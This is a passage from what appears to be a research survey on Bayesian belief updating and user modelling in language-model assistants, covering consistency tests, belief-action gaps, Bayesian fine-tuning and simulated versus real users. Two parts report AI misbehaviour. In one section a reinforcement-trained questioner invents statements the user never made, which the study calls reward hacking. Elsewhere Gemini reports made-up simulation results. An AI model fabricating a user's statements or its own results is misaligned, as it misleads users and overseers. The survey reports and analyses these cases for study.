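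Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Probabilities allow one exactly when they break the basic rules of probability, so the test needs no knowledge of how the election will turn out. Filbry and colleagues looked for violations of three rules, with ten sets of forecasting questions for each. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from separate conversations:

| Rule | Pair of claims | Probabilities |
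|---|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite add up to 1 | China will, or will not, blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 | 0.35 and 0.88 |
| A stronger claim is never more probable | Russia will control at least 70 per cent, or at least 75 per cent, of Donbas | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Wording makes no difference | Deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan will be at least 1,000, or will reach four figures | 0.03 and 0.10 |

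When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked one after another in a single conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one.

The test is harsh when the questions are asked separately, because it counts any difference, however small. The models answered with some randomness, so even asking the identical question twice could produce a Dutch book. The test is lenient within a single conversation, where a model that has already answered 0.6 only has to subtract that from 1. The result shows that newer models can apply the rules when their previous answers are in the conversation. But an assistant like BED-LLM collects its probabilities in hundreds of separate calls, where they are most likely to be inconsistent.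 Its code can rescale them to add up to 1, but it can't identify which of them was wrong.

### Updating on invented proteins

To measure updating, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about fictional proteins that cannot have appeared in any model's training data. Each puzzle has eight kinds of protein and six possible measurements. The prompt gives the prior, the exact distribution of every property for every protein, and the measurement results so far, and the model has to state the posterior.

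In a small example, a measurement of −1.47 comes from one of four proteins. For Xylocorein, the measured property has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which gives this result a density of 0.354. For Nebulase, with a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, the density is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically excluded, so with equal priors the posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 with reasoning switched off, but got the exact answer with reasoning on, when it worked through the densities one by one.

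The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_\theta b_{\text{exact}}(\theta)\,\log\frac{b_{\text{exact}}(\theta)}{b_{\text{LM}}(\theta)}$$

This measure is 0 when the model's beliefs are exactly right, and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It becomes very large when the model rules out something that is still quite possible, which is the mistake Filbry and colleagues most wanted to penalize.

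They also let each model choose its own measurements and compared it with an exact Bayesian program that did the same. The difference between the final probabilities the two gave the true protein shows how much harm bad updating does. Without reasoning, all five models ended more than 30 percentage points below the program. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability, and the older ones did little better than guessing.

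Reasoning removed most of the problem. On the simple puzzles, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many measurements they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's results. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off by the length limit. Reasoning was an inefficient way to do the calculation, because the models kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

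The hard puzzles have noisy measurements and properties that depend on each other, so the likelihood has no formula and the solver has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried one of these puzzles in three ways. The distances in the last row are calculated from the rounded probabilities, with each zero replaced by one millionth, as in the study.

| Protein | Exact | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
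|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Distance from exact | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that the problem needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results. Gemma 4 31B, also limited to reasoning, noticed that it couldn't run code. When instructed not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from averages and eliminated two proteins with a combined probability of 42 per cent. Given a Python environment, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

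On the hardest updates, ordinary code still does the calculation, but the language model writes that code as needed, so no designer has to foresee the problem.

### Agreement with itself

An assistant never receives a table of how likely each kind of user is to say each thing. Twenty Questions is closer to its situation, because nobody can supply exact likelihoods for every animal and every question. Filbry and colleagues therefore took the likelihoods from the language model. They asked it, one question at a time, how likely each answer was for a given animal, and multiplied those probabilities. They then compared the result with the posterior they got by asking the model whether the animal fits the whole conversation.

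Agreement between the two shows only that the model is consistent, so a model can pass the test and still be wrong. In the satay example, a model that overestimates how many people are simply tired of satay will put the probability of a peanut allergy at 0.18 instead of 0.57. The test will not detect this error, because the model's own likelihoods also imply 0.18.

By this standard, models without reasoning were inconsistent after a few questions, and the weaker ones hardly ever found the animal. Reasoning improved all three newer models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

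Filbry and colleagues then reran BED-LLM on the three newer models and compared it with a plain prompt with reasoning on. The prompt tells the model to list up to ten animals that still fit, draft up to ten questions, calculate the information gain of each, and ask the best one. It did at least as well as BED-LLM throughout the game, and better in parts. On the models of 2024 and 2025, BED-LLM had led plain prompting by an average of 37 points.

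The result is good evidence that a designer no longer needs separate code to play this game well. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian structure itself, because the prompt describes BED-LLM's procedure almost step by step. The answers are also facts about animals, which the models have learned well, unlike a user's preferences.

### When exact updating makes things worse

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a language model to take in evidence, and measured how far each one departs from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly exact, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. They infer from this that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified.

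Bayes' rule makes the best use of correct likelihoods, but it loses that advantage when they are wrong. They can be wrong because the assistant treats related remarks as independent. Suppose the user says "no satay tonight" and a minute later "really, anything but satay", and the assistant gives each remark a likelihood of 0.6 if the user has an allergy and 0.05 if not. If it multiplies these likelihoods across the two remarks, the probability of an allergy rises from 0.1 to 0.57 and then to 0.94. The second remark only repeats the first, so it should hardly change the probability. A language model that reads both together may well treat them as one piece of evidence, which departs from the assistant's formula but gives a better answer. AutoToM's loss of accuracy when it used every step of a story may have had a similar cause.

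This also explains why Filbry and colleagues found that departures from Bayes' rule hurt performance. In ProteinWorld the likelihoods are correct by construction, so on average nothing can beat the exact update. Preference inference is more like Chen and colleagues' case, because the likelihoods come from the language model and, as LAIP's results with weaker models showed, exact arithmetic can't correct poor likelihoods.

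Models can also update well from a bad prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models began with biased expectations about coins but came close to Bayesian updating once they had seen enough flips. An assistant that asks two questions about dinner doesn't get enough evidence to correct a bad prior.

### The martingale test

We can check a model's updating without knowing the right answer, because a Bayesian's probability after seeing the evidence must, on average, equal the probability before. With the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.05, the user mentions satay with probability 0.105, which raises the probability of the allergy to 0.571. If the user doesn't mention it, the probability falls to 0.045. The average is 0.105 × 0.571 + 0.895 × 0.045, which equals the original 0.1. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The probabilities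 in the imagined penguin example from the discussion of BED-LLM fail this test, since the penguin's probability nearly tripled before anyone had answered.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They had a second language model read off how confident a model sounded at each step of its reasoning, then fitted a line:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + c$$

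If updates are unpredictable, $M$ should be zero. A positive $M$ means that strong opinions tend to get stronger regardless of what the reasoning contains. When models reasoned on their own, $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from a debating forum. If $M$ is 0.1 and one belief starts 0.5 higher than another, the gap between them grows by 0.05 with each step. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference on average. On the forecasting questions, where the outcome is known, a higher $M$ was associated with worse predictions.

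The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and others of that generation, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The danger is that if thinking about a request makes an assistant surer of its first guess when it has learned nothing new, it will see less value in asking questions and less reason to defer.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that some of these violations fade. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. However, settled probabilities can still be wrong, and a user will not wait through five rounds of the same question.

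The evidence from longer interactions points the other way. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in games with hidden information, including a form of poker and repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. As the repeated games went on, the models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule, and the models gave too much weight to the first and latest observations. An assistant that updated this way might overlook a restriction the user mentioned between the opening request and the latest remark.

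### Beliefs that don't reach the action

Sobotka and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the hidden facts of the game from the models' internal activity just before they chose a move. In four out of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements. The models often failed to use the information that the probes found, and playing the best response to it would have raised their payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

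Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this kind of failure as the reward an agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own beliefs. For a belief $b$ and a chosen action $a$, the gap is

$$\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,U(\theta,a') \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,U(\theta,a)$$

In the dinner example, an assistant that correctly gives the allergy a probability of 0.1 but cooks the peanut dish anyway has a gap of 0.5 − (−1.1) = 1.6.

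Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, walk through a maze with a key and a locked door. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it. The averages are rough because the researchers had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. These inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

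The failure may be smaller in better models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that models report with those implied by their decisions, and finds only small discrepancies for the strongest models. But accurate updating does not guarantee good decisions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) followed seven models over many turns and found that better inference about the hidden facts did not reliably lead to better predictions.

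### Training the update into the model

A designer can also use an explicit Bayesian program to train a language model, then leave the program out of the finished assistant. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this for flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the simulated user prefers. Users differ in their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price, and there are only 624 possible users, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

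They fine-tuned small models on conversations in which the assistant's part came from this program, including its wrong guesses. For comparison, they trained others on an assistant that always knew the right flight. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new flights after one round and after five:

| Model | Untrained | Taught the right answers | Taught the Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
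| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The exact program went from 58 to 81 per cent, and human participants went from 39 to 47. Before training, the three small models learned almost nothing after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

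A model learns more from the Bayesian guesses, even the wrong ones, than from the right answers. In the first round nobody can know what the user likes, so a model trained on right answers has to imitate choices it cannot infer. The Bayesian guesses follow from the evidence, so a model can learn how to make them. The trained models also improved at recommending hotels and real products in a web shop, where writing an exact Bayesian program would be hard.

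The simulated users had fixed preferences that fit the program's list, and the program began by treating all 624 possibilities on it as equally likely. Qiu and colleagues found that other priors worked about as well for teaching, but any such assumptions end up in the model's weights. If a company discovers it has misjudged its customers, it can edit an explicit prior in a few minutes, but it might have to retrain a model that learned from one.

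*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) also trained the model to choose questions. The teacher picks the question with the highest expected information gain and keeps an approximate posterior. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, learned three tasks: working out hidden logic circuits, guessing a secret word, and recommending a film after ten comparisons between films. The film task is much like OPEN's, with eight hidden preference weights and a Bradley–Terry likelihood.

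One group of students learned only the teacher's questions and final decisions. Another also learned to write down the teacher's beliefs before each move.

| Task | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully solved (%) | 0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Best film recommended (%) | 3.2 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| Attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

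Writing beliefs down made little difference for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution, but a large difference for films. There, the students trained only on actions asked fairly good questions but couldn't turn the replies into a recommendation. When Li and colleagues applied an exact calculation to the same conversations, they recovered much of the teacher's success.

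After training on two of the tasks, a student did no better on the third than the untrained model, and in one case it did worse. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose flight, hotel and product tasks all require inferring from someone's choices which features they like. Moving from circuits to films changes the hidden variable, the questions and the final calculation. A trained assistant can therefore probably apply what it learned from one kind of shopping to another, but there is no evidence yet that it learns to infer intents in general.

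Training doesn't remove the need for an explicit model either. To build the teacher, somebody still has to write down the possible intents and the likelihood, and nobody can do that for a request like "plan my holiday".

### What a written belief is still good for

Filbry and colleagues recommend giving language models more freedom to reason and run code, but they would keep an explicit record of beliefs. One reason is that a model's estimates can change between conversations. If a user comes back a week later, a model that starts afresh may estimate the probability of the allergy at 0.1, when its earlier estimate was 0.57. Storing the number prevents this and lets a person read and correct the assistant's assumptions.

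An explicit belief also lets code choose the action. If code picks the action with the highest expected reward, the gap that Okcu and colleagues measured is zero by construction, at least under the beliefs and rewards it is given. A designer can raise the penalty for serving peanuts to an allergic guest from 20 to 200 and know that the assistant will need to be surer before it cooks without asking. If the model chooses the action itself, the designer can only change the prompt and test what happens.

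Language models may need this help more for choosing questions than for updating. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that reasoning brings models' inferences closer to people's, but that models still differ from people in how they choose what to sample. In the REVOIR tests, higher reasoning effort made a model less likely to ask for clarification.

A written belief can also preserve a mistake. In about 2 per cent of the word games, Li and colleagues' student dropped the secret word from its list of candidates. It then repeated the same guess until the game ended, because the teacher never made this error and so never showed how to recover from it. An assistant that keeps the conversation as well as the list could rebuild the list when nothing on it fits the user's answers.

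## Language-model user models compared with real people

An assistant needs a user model, whatever updating method it uses. In most of the systems so far, a language model supplies at least part of the user model, and in many of the experiments another language model also simulated the user. Both practices assume that language models can predict how people behave. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing the models' predictions with people's actual choices, and simulated conversations with real ones.

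### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used 9,831 problems about choosing between gambles from choices13k, a public dataset in which at least 15 people answered each problem. A problem might offer $5 for certain or an even chance of $12. The rational benchmark is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff.

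Five language models, all from 2024, had to predict what one participant would choose. All but Claude 3 Opus also predicted what share of participants would pick each gamble, and made the choices themselves as if they were participants. Results were similar across the three tasks. The table gives correlations for the first, with an immediate answer and with step-by-step reasoning:

| Predictor | Immediate answer: with people | Immediate answer: with benchmark | Reasoning: with people | Reasoning: with benchmark |
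|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the benchmark. Reasoning moved GPT-4 Turbo's predictions most of the way to the benchmark but hardly any closer to people's choices. Without reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy rather than too rational, and GPT-4 Turbo seems to have ignored the probabilities altogether in some problems. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

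With reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time. This isn't a mistake in itself, because if 60 per cent of people take the sure $5, the best guess about any one of them is that they will take it. But the models' predictions followed the benchmark nearly as closely when they were asked what share of people would choose each gamble, a question they could have answered with "60 per cent".

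A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. It reused 47 choices from a 2017 psychology study, such as someone taking candy X instead of candies A and B together. For each of the 1,081 possible pairs of choices, the language models judged which choice suggested a stronger liking for X. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a Bayesian calculation that assumes a noisily rational chooser. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation with people fell to 0.87.

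So GPT-4o interpreted choices much as a human onlooker would, as CLIPS did with scripted requests. But human onlookers, like GPT-4o, overestimate other people's rationality. This mistake may do little harm when users are trying to be understood, because they expect a listener to interpret their message as a person would. But someone who buys travel insurance isn't sending a message, and an assistant that assumes too much rationality can draw the wrong conclusion from the purchase.

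### Newer models

Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 also stay close to expected value. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with payoff maximizing. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, partly because the gambles resemble classic ones on which people depart from payoff maximizing. Conversational models were less rational than the reasoning models, but their choices were not much closer to people's. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

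*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure option and 3 per cent of the time when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed average value less closely, at 84 and 11 per cent. When the two options were worth the same on average, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3 took the gamble 26 to 38 per cent of the time, so they mildly preferred the sure option.

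Shopping is closer to what an assistant has to understand. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. The prompt described each purchase as either a treat or routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was described as a treat, and research on consumers has found the same tendency in people. Under the theory the researchers tested, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat. Among the ten models whose probabilities the researchers could read, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes.

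The study compared the models with a theory, not with a matched group of shoppers. Still, it shows how a user model could predict choices correctly and still mislead an assistant that infers preference weights. For example, if someone buys expensive jam as a present, the assistant has to work out whether they care about quality in general or only when buying presents.

Some evidence points the other way. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, though more rational answers to questions about probabilities. Claude 3 Opus agreed with the human majority on four of six preference questions. But the models tested are as old as those in Liu and colleagues' study, and many of the questions are famous enough to appear in the training text along with the usual human answer.

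All four studies measured what models choose for themselves, but an assistant needs to predict what its user would choose. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model's own choices were similar to its predictions of other people's. If that is still true, a reasoning model used as a likelihood will overestimate how consistent users are. The 2026 results make this plausible but don't test it.

### What an overly rational user model does to the posterior

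In the noisily rational formula, $\beta$ sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether a user prefers spicy or mild food. The preferred dish is worth $\Delta u$ more to the user than the other. Each time the user picks a spicy dish, the odds of "prefers spicy" rise by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta u}$, and each mild dish lowers them by the same factor. If the two intents start out equally likely, then after $n_+$ spicy and $n_-$ mild choices

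$$\log\frac{b(\text{spicy})}{b(\text{mild})} = (n_+ - n_-)\,\beta\,\Delta u$$

Say the user has picked spicy three times and mild once, and $\Delta u = 1$. The value of asking is the chance that the assistant would otherwise serve the wrong dish:

| $\beta$ in the user model | Chance of picking the less-liked dish | Posterior for "prefers spicy" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
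| 3 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 or 3, equally likely at first | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the true $\beta$ is 0.5 and asking reduces the reward by 0.05, the assistant should ask, which gives an expected reward of 0.95. An assistant that assumes $\beta = 3$ serves the spicy dish without asking. It calculates an expected reward of 0.998 but gets 0.73 on average. It also assigns almost no value to letting the user overrule it.

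As the last row shows, keeping the assistant uncertain about $\beta$ is a simple way to stop it from becoming overconfident about the user. The one mild choice would be unlikely at $\beta = 3$, so it is evidence for the lower value. CLIPS does something similar.

A wrong $\beta$ changes the assistant's confidence but not which intent the choices support. With enough choices, the assistant would still identify the right intent, so the error matters most when it has seen only a few, as at the start of a conversation.

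Systematic departures from rationality are worse. A traveller might always pay 60 francs extra to make a 300-franc ticket refundable, which saves money on average only if they cancel more than one trip in five. This traveller cancels one in twenty but hates losing money. An assistant that assumes a noisily rational buyer who cares only about average costs will infer that the traveller's plans are unreliable. Each further ticket strengthens that inference, and lowering $\beta$ only slows this down.

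### How accurate does the user model have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but their worst cases require biases constructed to produce such errors. Under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the user model reliably helps.

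Skalse and Abate reached a less hopeful conclusion. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they worked out exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. Under the noisily rational model, the inferred reward is still right when $\beta$ is wrong, as in the dinner example with unlimited data, but it can be wrong when the model makes a wrong assumption about how much the person cares about the future. Their 2024 sequel showed that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

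The two pairs of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which errors can occur. Nobody knows which assumptions hold for an assistant built on a language model, since nobody has written down the model's errors about people.

The noisily rational formula also requires a list of the options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines the effects of errors in this list. Some errors make no difference on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. For example, a restaurant rates its dishes for heat from 0 to 10, but only a 0 and a 2 are left. A user who likes spicy food orders the 2, the hottest dish available. An assistant that assumes the whole menu was available infers that the user likes mild food.

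A language model that scores "she ordered the 2" must also infer the alternatives unless the conversation mentions them. LAIP did well in the test with Alice's lunches, but the description in that test included the circumstances.

### Simulated customers and real ones

A language model can differ from a person in more ways when it has to hold a conversation. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service requests about flights and online orders, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent for both.

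The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from people's:

| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
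| Changing approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for details, a human participant typed only a name and a postcode, got an error, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which agrees poorly with the participants' own verdicts. Participants judged 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. A language model can't simply replace the participants as judge either, since GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18 per cent. These errors are a reason to be cautious about the GOOD and BED-LLM experiments in which language models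 graded the results.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulators predict which tasks are hard. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the simulator moved the success rate on the retail tasks from 67 to 76 per cent. The researchers then gave people in four countries 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes (zero to five) in five simulated runs.

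Participants in the United States succeeded on 31 per cent of attempts at tasks where the simulator had always failed, and on 39 per cent where it had succeeded three times out of five. Chance probably explains some of the first difference, because a simulator that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth, but it is a less likely explanation for the second. The average success rate was 45 per cent with these participants and 50 per cent in the simulated runs used to pick the tasks, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the disagreement.

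The simulator also predicted success less accurately for some groups than for others. Among American participants, its average error was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Their actual success rates were 51 per cent and 39 per cent, respectively. If the same gap in accuracy exists in a language model's likelihoods, the assistant will draw worse inferences about some groups of users even when it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

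### Twenty-four simulators and the people they imitate

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) started from real requests, whereas both of the previous studies used people who were acting out a task. Its data were 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with OpenAI models. A language model extracted each user's goal, and 24 simulators played users with those goals. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how much the distributions of real and simulated users across the clusters differed.

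On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The best general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.25 and 0.47 on the same tasks. Larger models weren't consistently better. For every simulator, a simple classifier distinguished real users' descriptions from simulated ones at least 91 per cent of the time.

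On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some user behaviour well, such as rejecting a solution and asking for another. It rarely imitated terse users who gave orders, and it added greetings and thanks that real users mostly leave out.

Many simulators were much closer to each other than to people. Two simulators differed by less than 0.10 in 30 per cent of comparisons. This weakens the evidence from the BED-LLM test in which one language model asked the questions and another answered.

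The studies don't agree on which simulator is best. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people, was about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro on Mehri and colleagues' coding tasks. In customer service, however, HumanLM-opinion had the lowest overall score of the main simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the trained simulators' difficulty in following complex role instructions. A simulator that imitates users well on one kind of task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

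### A questioner that invented the user's statements

An assistant trained on a simulator can learn habits that work only with that simulator. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case from February 2026 in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to ask five questions about how a user would like a problem explained, and rewarded it only for how well the final explanation suited the user's hidden preferences. In one version of the experiment, the simulated user was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer.

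In the conversation printed in the paper, the questioner starts by telling the simulated user, "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", although the user had not mentioned one. The other four questions also assume things the user never said, including a preference for "auditory repetition". The user never objects, and replies that it has no strong preference or that the assistant should do whatever it thinks best.

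Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to earn reward without doing the task. The one conversation they print supports a weaker conclusion, that the inventions seem to have gone unpenalized. The simulator didn't say "I never said that", and the reward didn't account for the false claims. Four of the five answers contained no useful information, so it isn't clear that the inventions earned any reward. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. For their main results, the researchers used a simulated user who answers briefly and volunteers nothing.

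The false statements could also corrupt an explicit posterior. In systems such as GOOD and REVOIR, if the assistant says "You mentioned a peanut allergy" and the user does not deny it, a language model may treat the allergy as established, even though only the assistant mentioned it.

Bose and colleagues' own system, CAPE, is designed so that it cannot make up an earlier answer, though it can still ask a useless question. It learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together, picks questions from a fixed list of 15 topics, and updates its estimates with Bayes' rule. In tests that also used simulated users, its explanations achieved 77 to 87 per cent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the user would bring, compared with 55 to 76 per cent for the main reinforcement-learning version.

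### Results that rest on simulated users

OPEN and AssistanceZero included studies with real participants, and Agentic-Priors predicted real people's recorded choices. The evidence for BED-LLM and REVOIR comes almost entirely from simulated users, as does much of the evidence for GOOD. The absolute success rates reported for these three are therefore probably higher than they would be with real people.

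It is harder to say whether simulators overstate or understate the value of asking questions. Simulated users tend to volunteer details in their first message, which makes questions less necessary, but they also answer questions fully, which makes each question more useful. In the dinner example with an allergy probability of 0.1, asking raises the expected reward by 0.45 if everyone answers clearly. If three users in ten reply "whatever you think is best", regardless of whether they have an allergy, the gain falls to about 0.32. If the user has already mentioned the allergy, the gain is zero. REVOIR's test with inattentive users covers dismissive replies like these, but not terse, partial or irritated ones.

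Comparisons between methods are safer, as long as the simulator's oddities help every method equally. That condition may fail when one method contains its own model of the user. In the breakfast test, REVOIR's user model was almost correct by construction. Its competitors lacked this advantage, which would disappear with a real person.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a workable compromise in which researchers compare many systems using simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

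### What prompting and human data have repaired

Prompting a model to act more like a real user does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but it went from expressing uncertainty about as often as people did to about twice as often. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it became worse at predicting when the agent would succeed. Zhou and colleagues tested only one such prompt, on 50 tasks.

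Mixing simulators had a small effect. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the difference from real users on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two simulators that behave alike didn't help.

Training on human data has worked better for matching people's responses. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on choices13k. It predicted people's choices between gambles about as well as models built for that purpose. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Kolluri and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on past social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers.

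*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* provides the best evidence that fine-tuning a simulator on real users' messages helps the assistant trained with it. The study trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare them. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages won 58.1 per cent.

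Role-playing simulators were more useful for training the assistant when they were given personas and real opening messages, but they were still less useful than the fine-tuned simulator in automatic tests on real requests. A larger simulator model helped only if it was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-playing one was largest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or coding, which fits the idea that the assistant had learned about users rather than the subject.

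A designer could also use a fine-tuned simulator, instead of a role-playing prompt, as the likelihood in the explicit Bayesian layer. That would help more with matching the tone and brevity of real messages than with missing intents. The researchers had a language model summarize each WildChat user's intent from the finished conversation, so the training data connect people's words only with wishes they eventually expressed, and would leave out an allergy that a user never mentioned.

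## The off-switch game with a language-model prior

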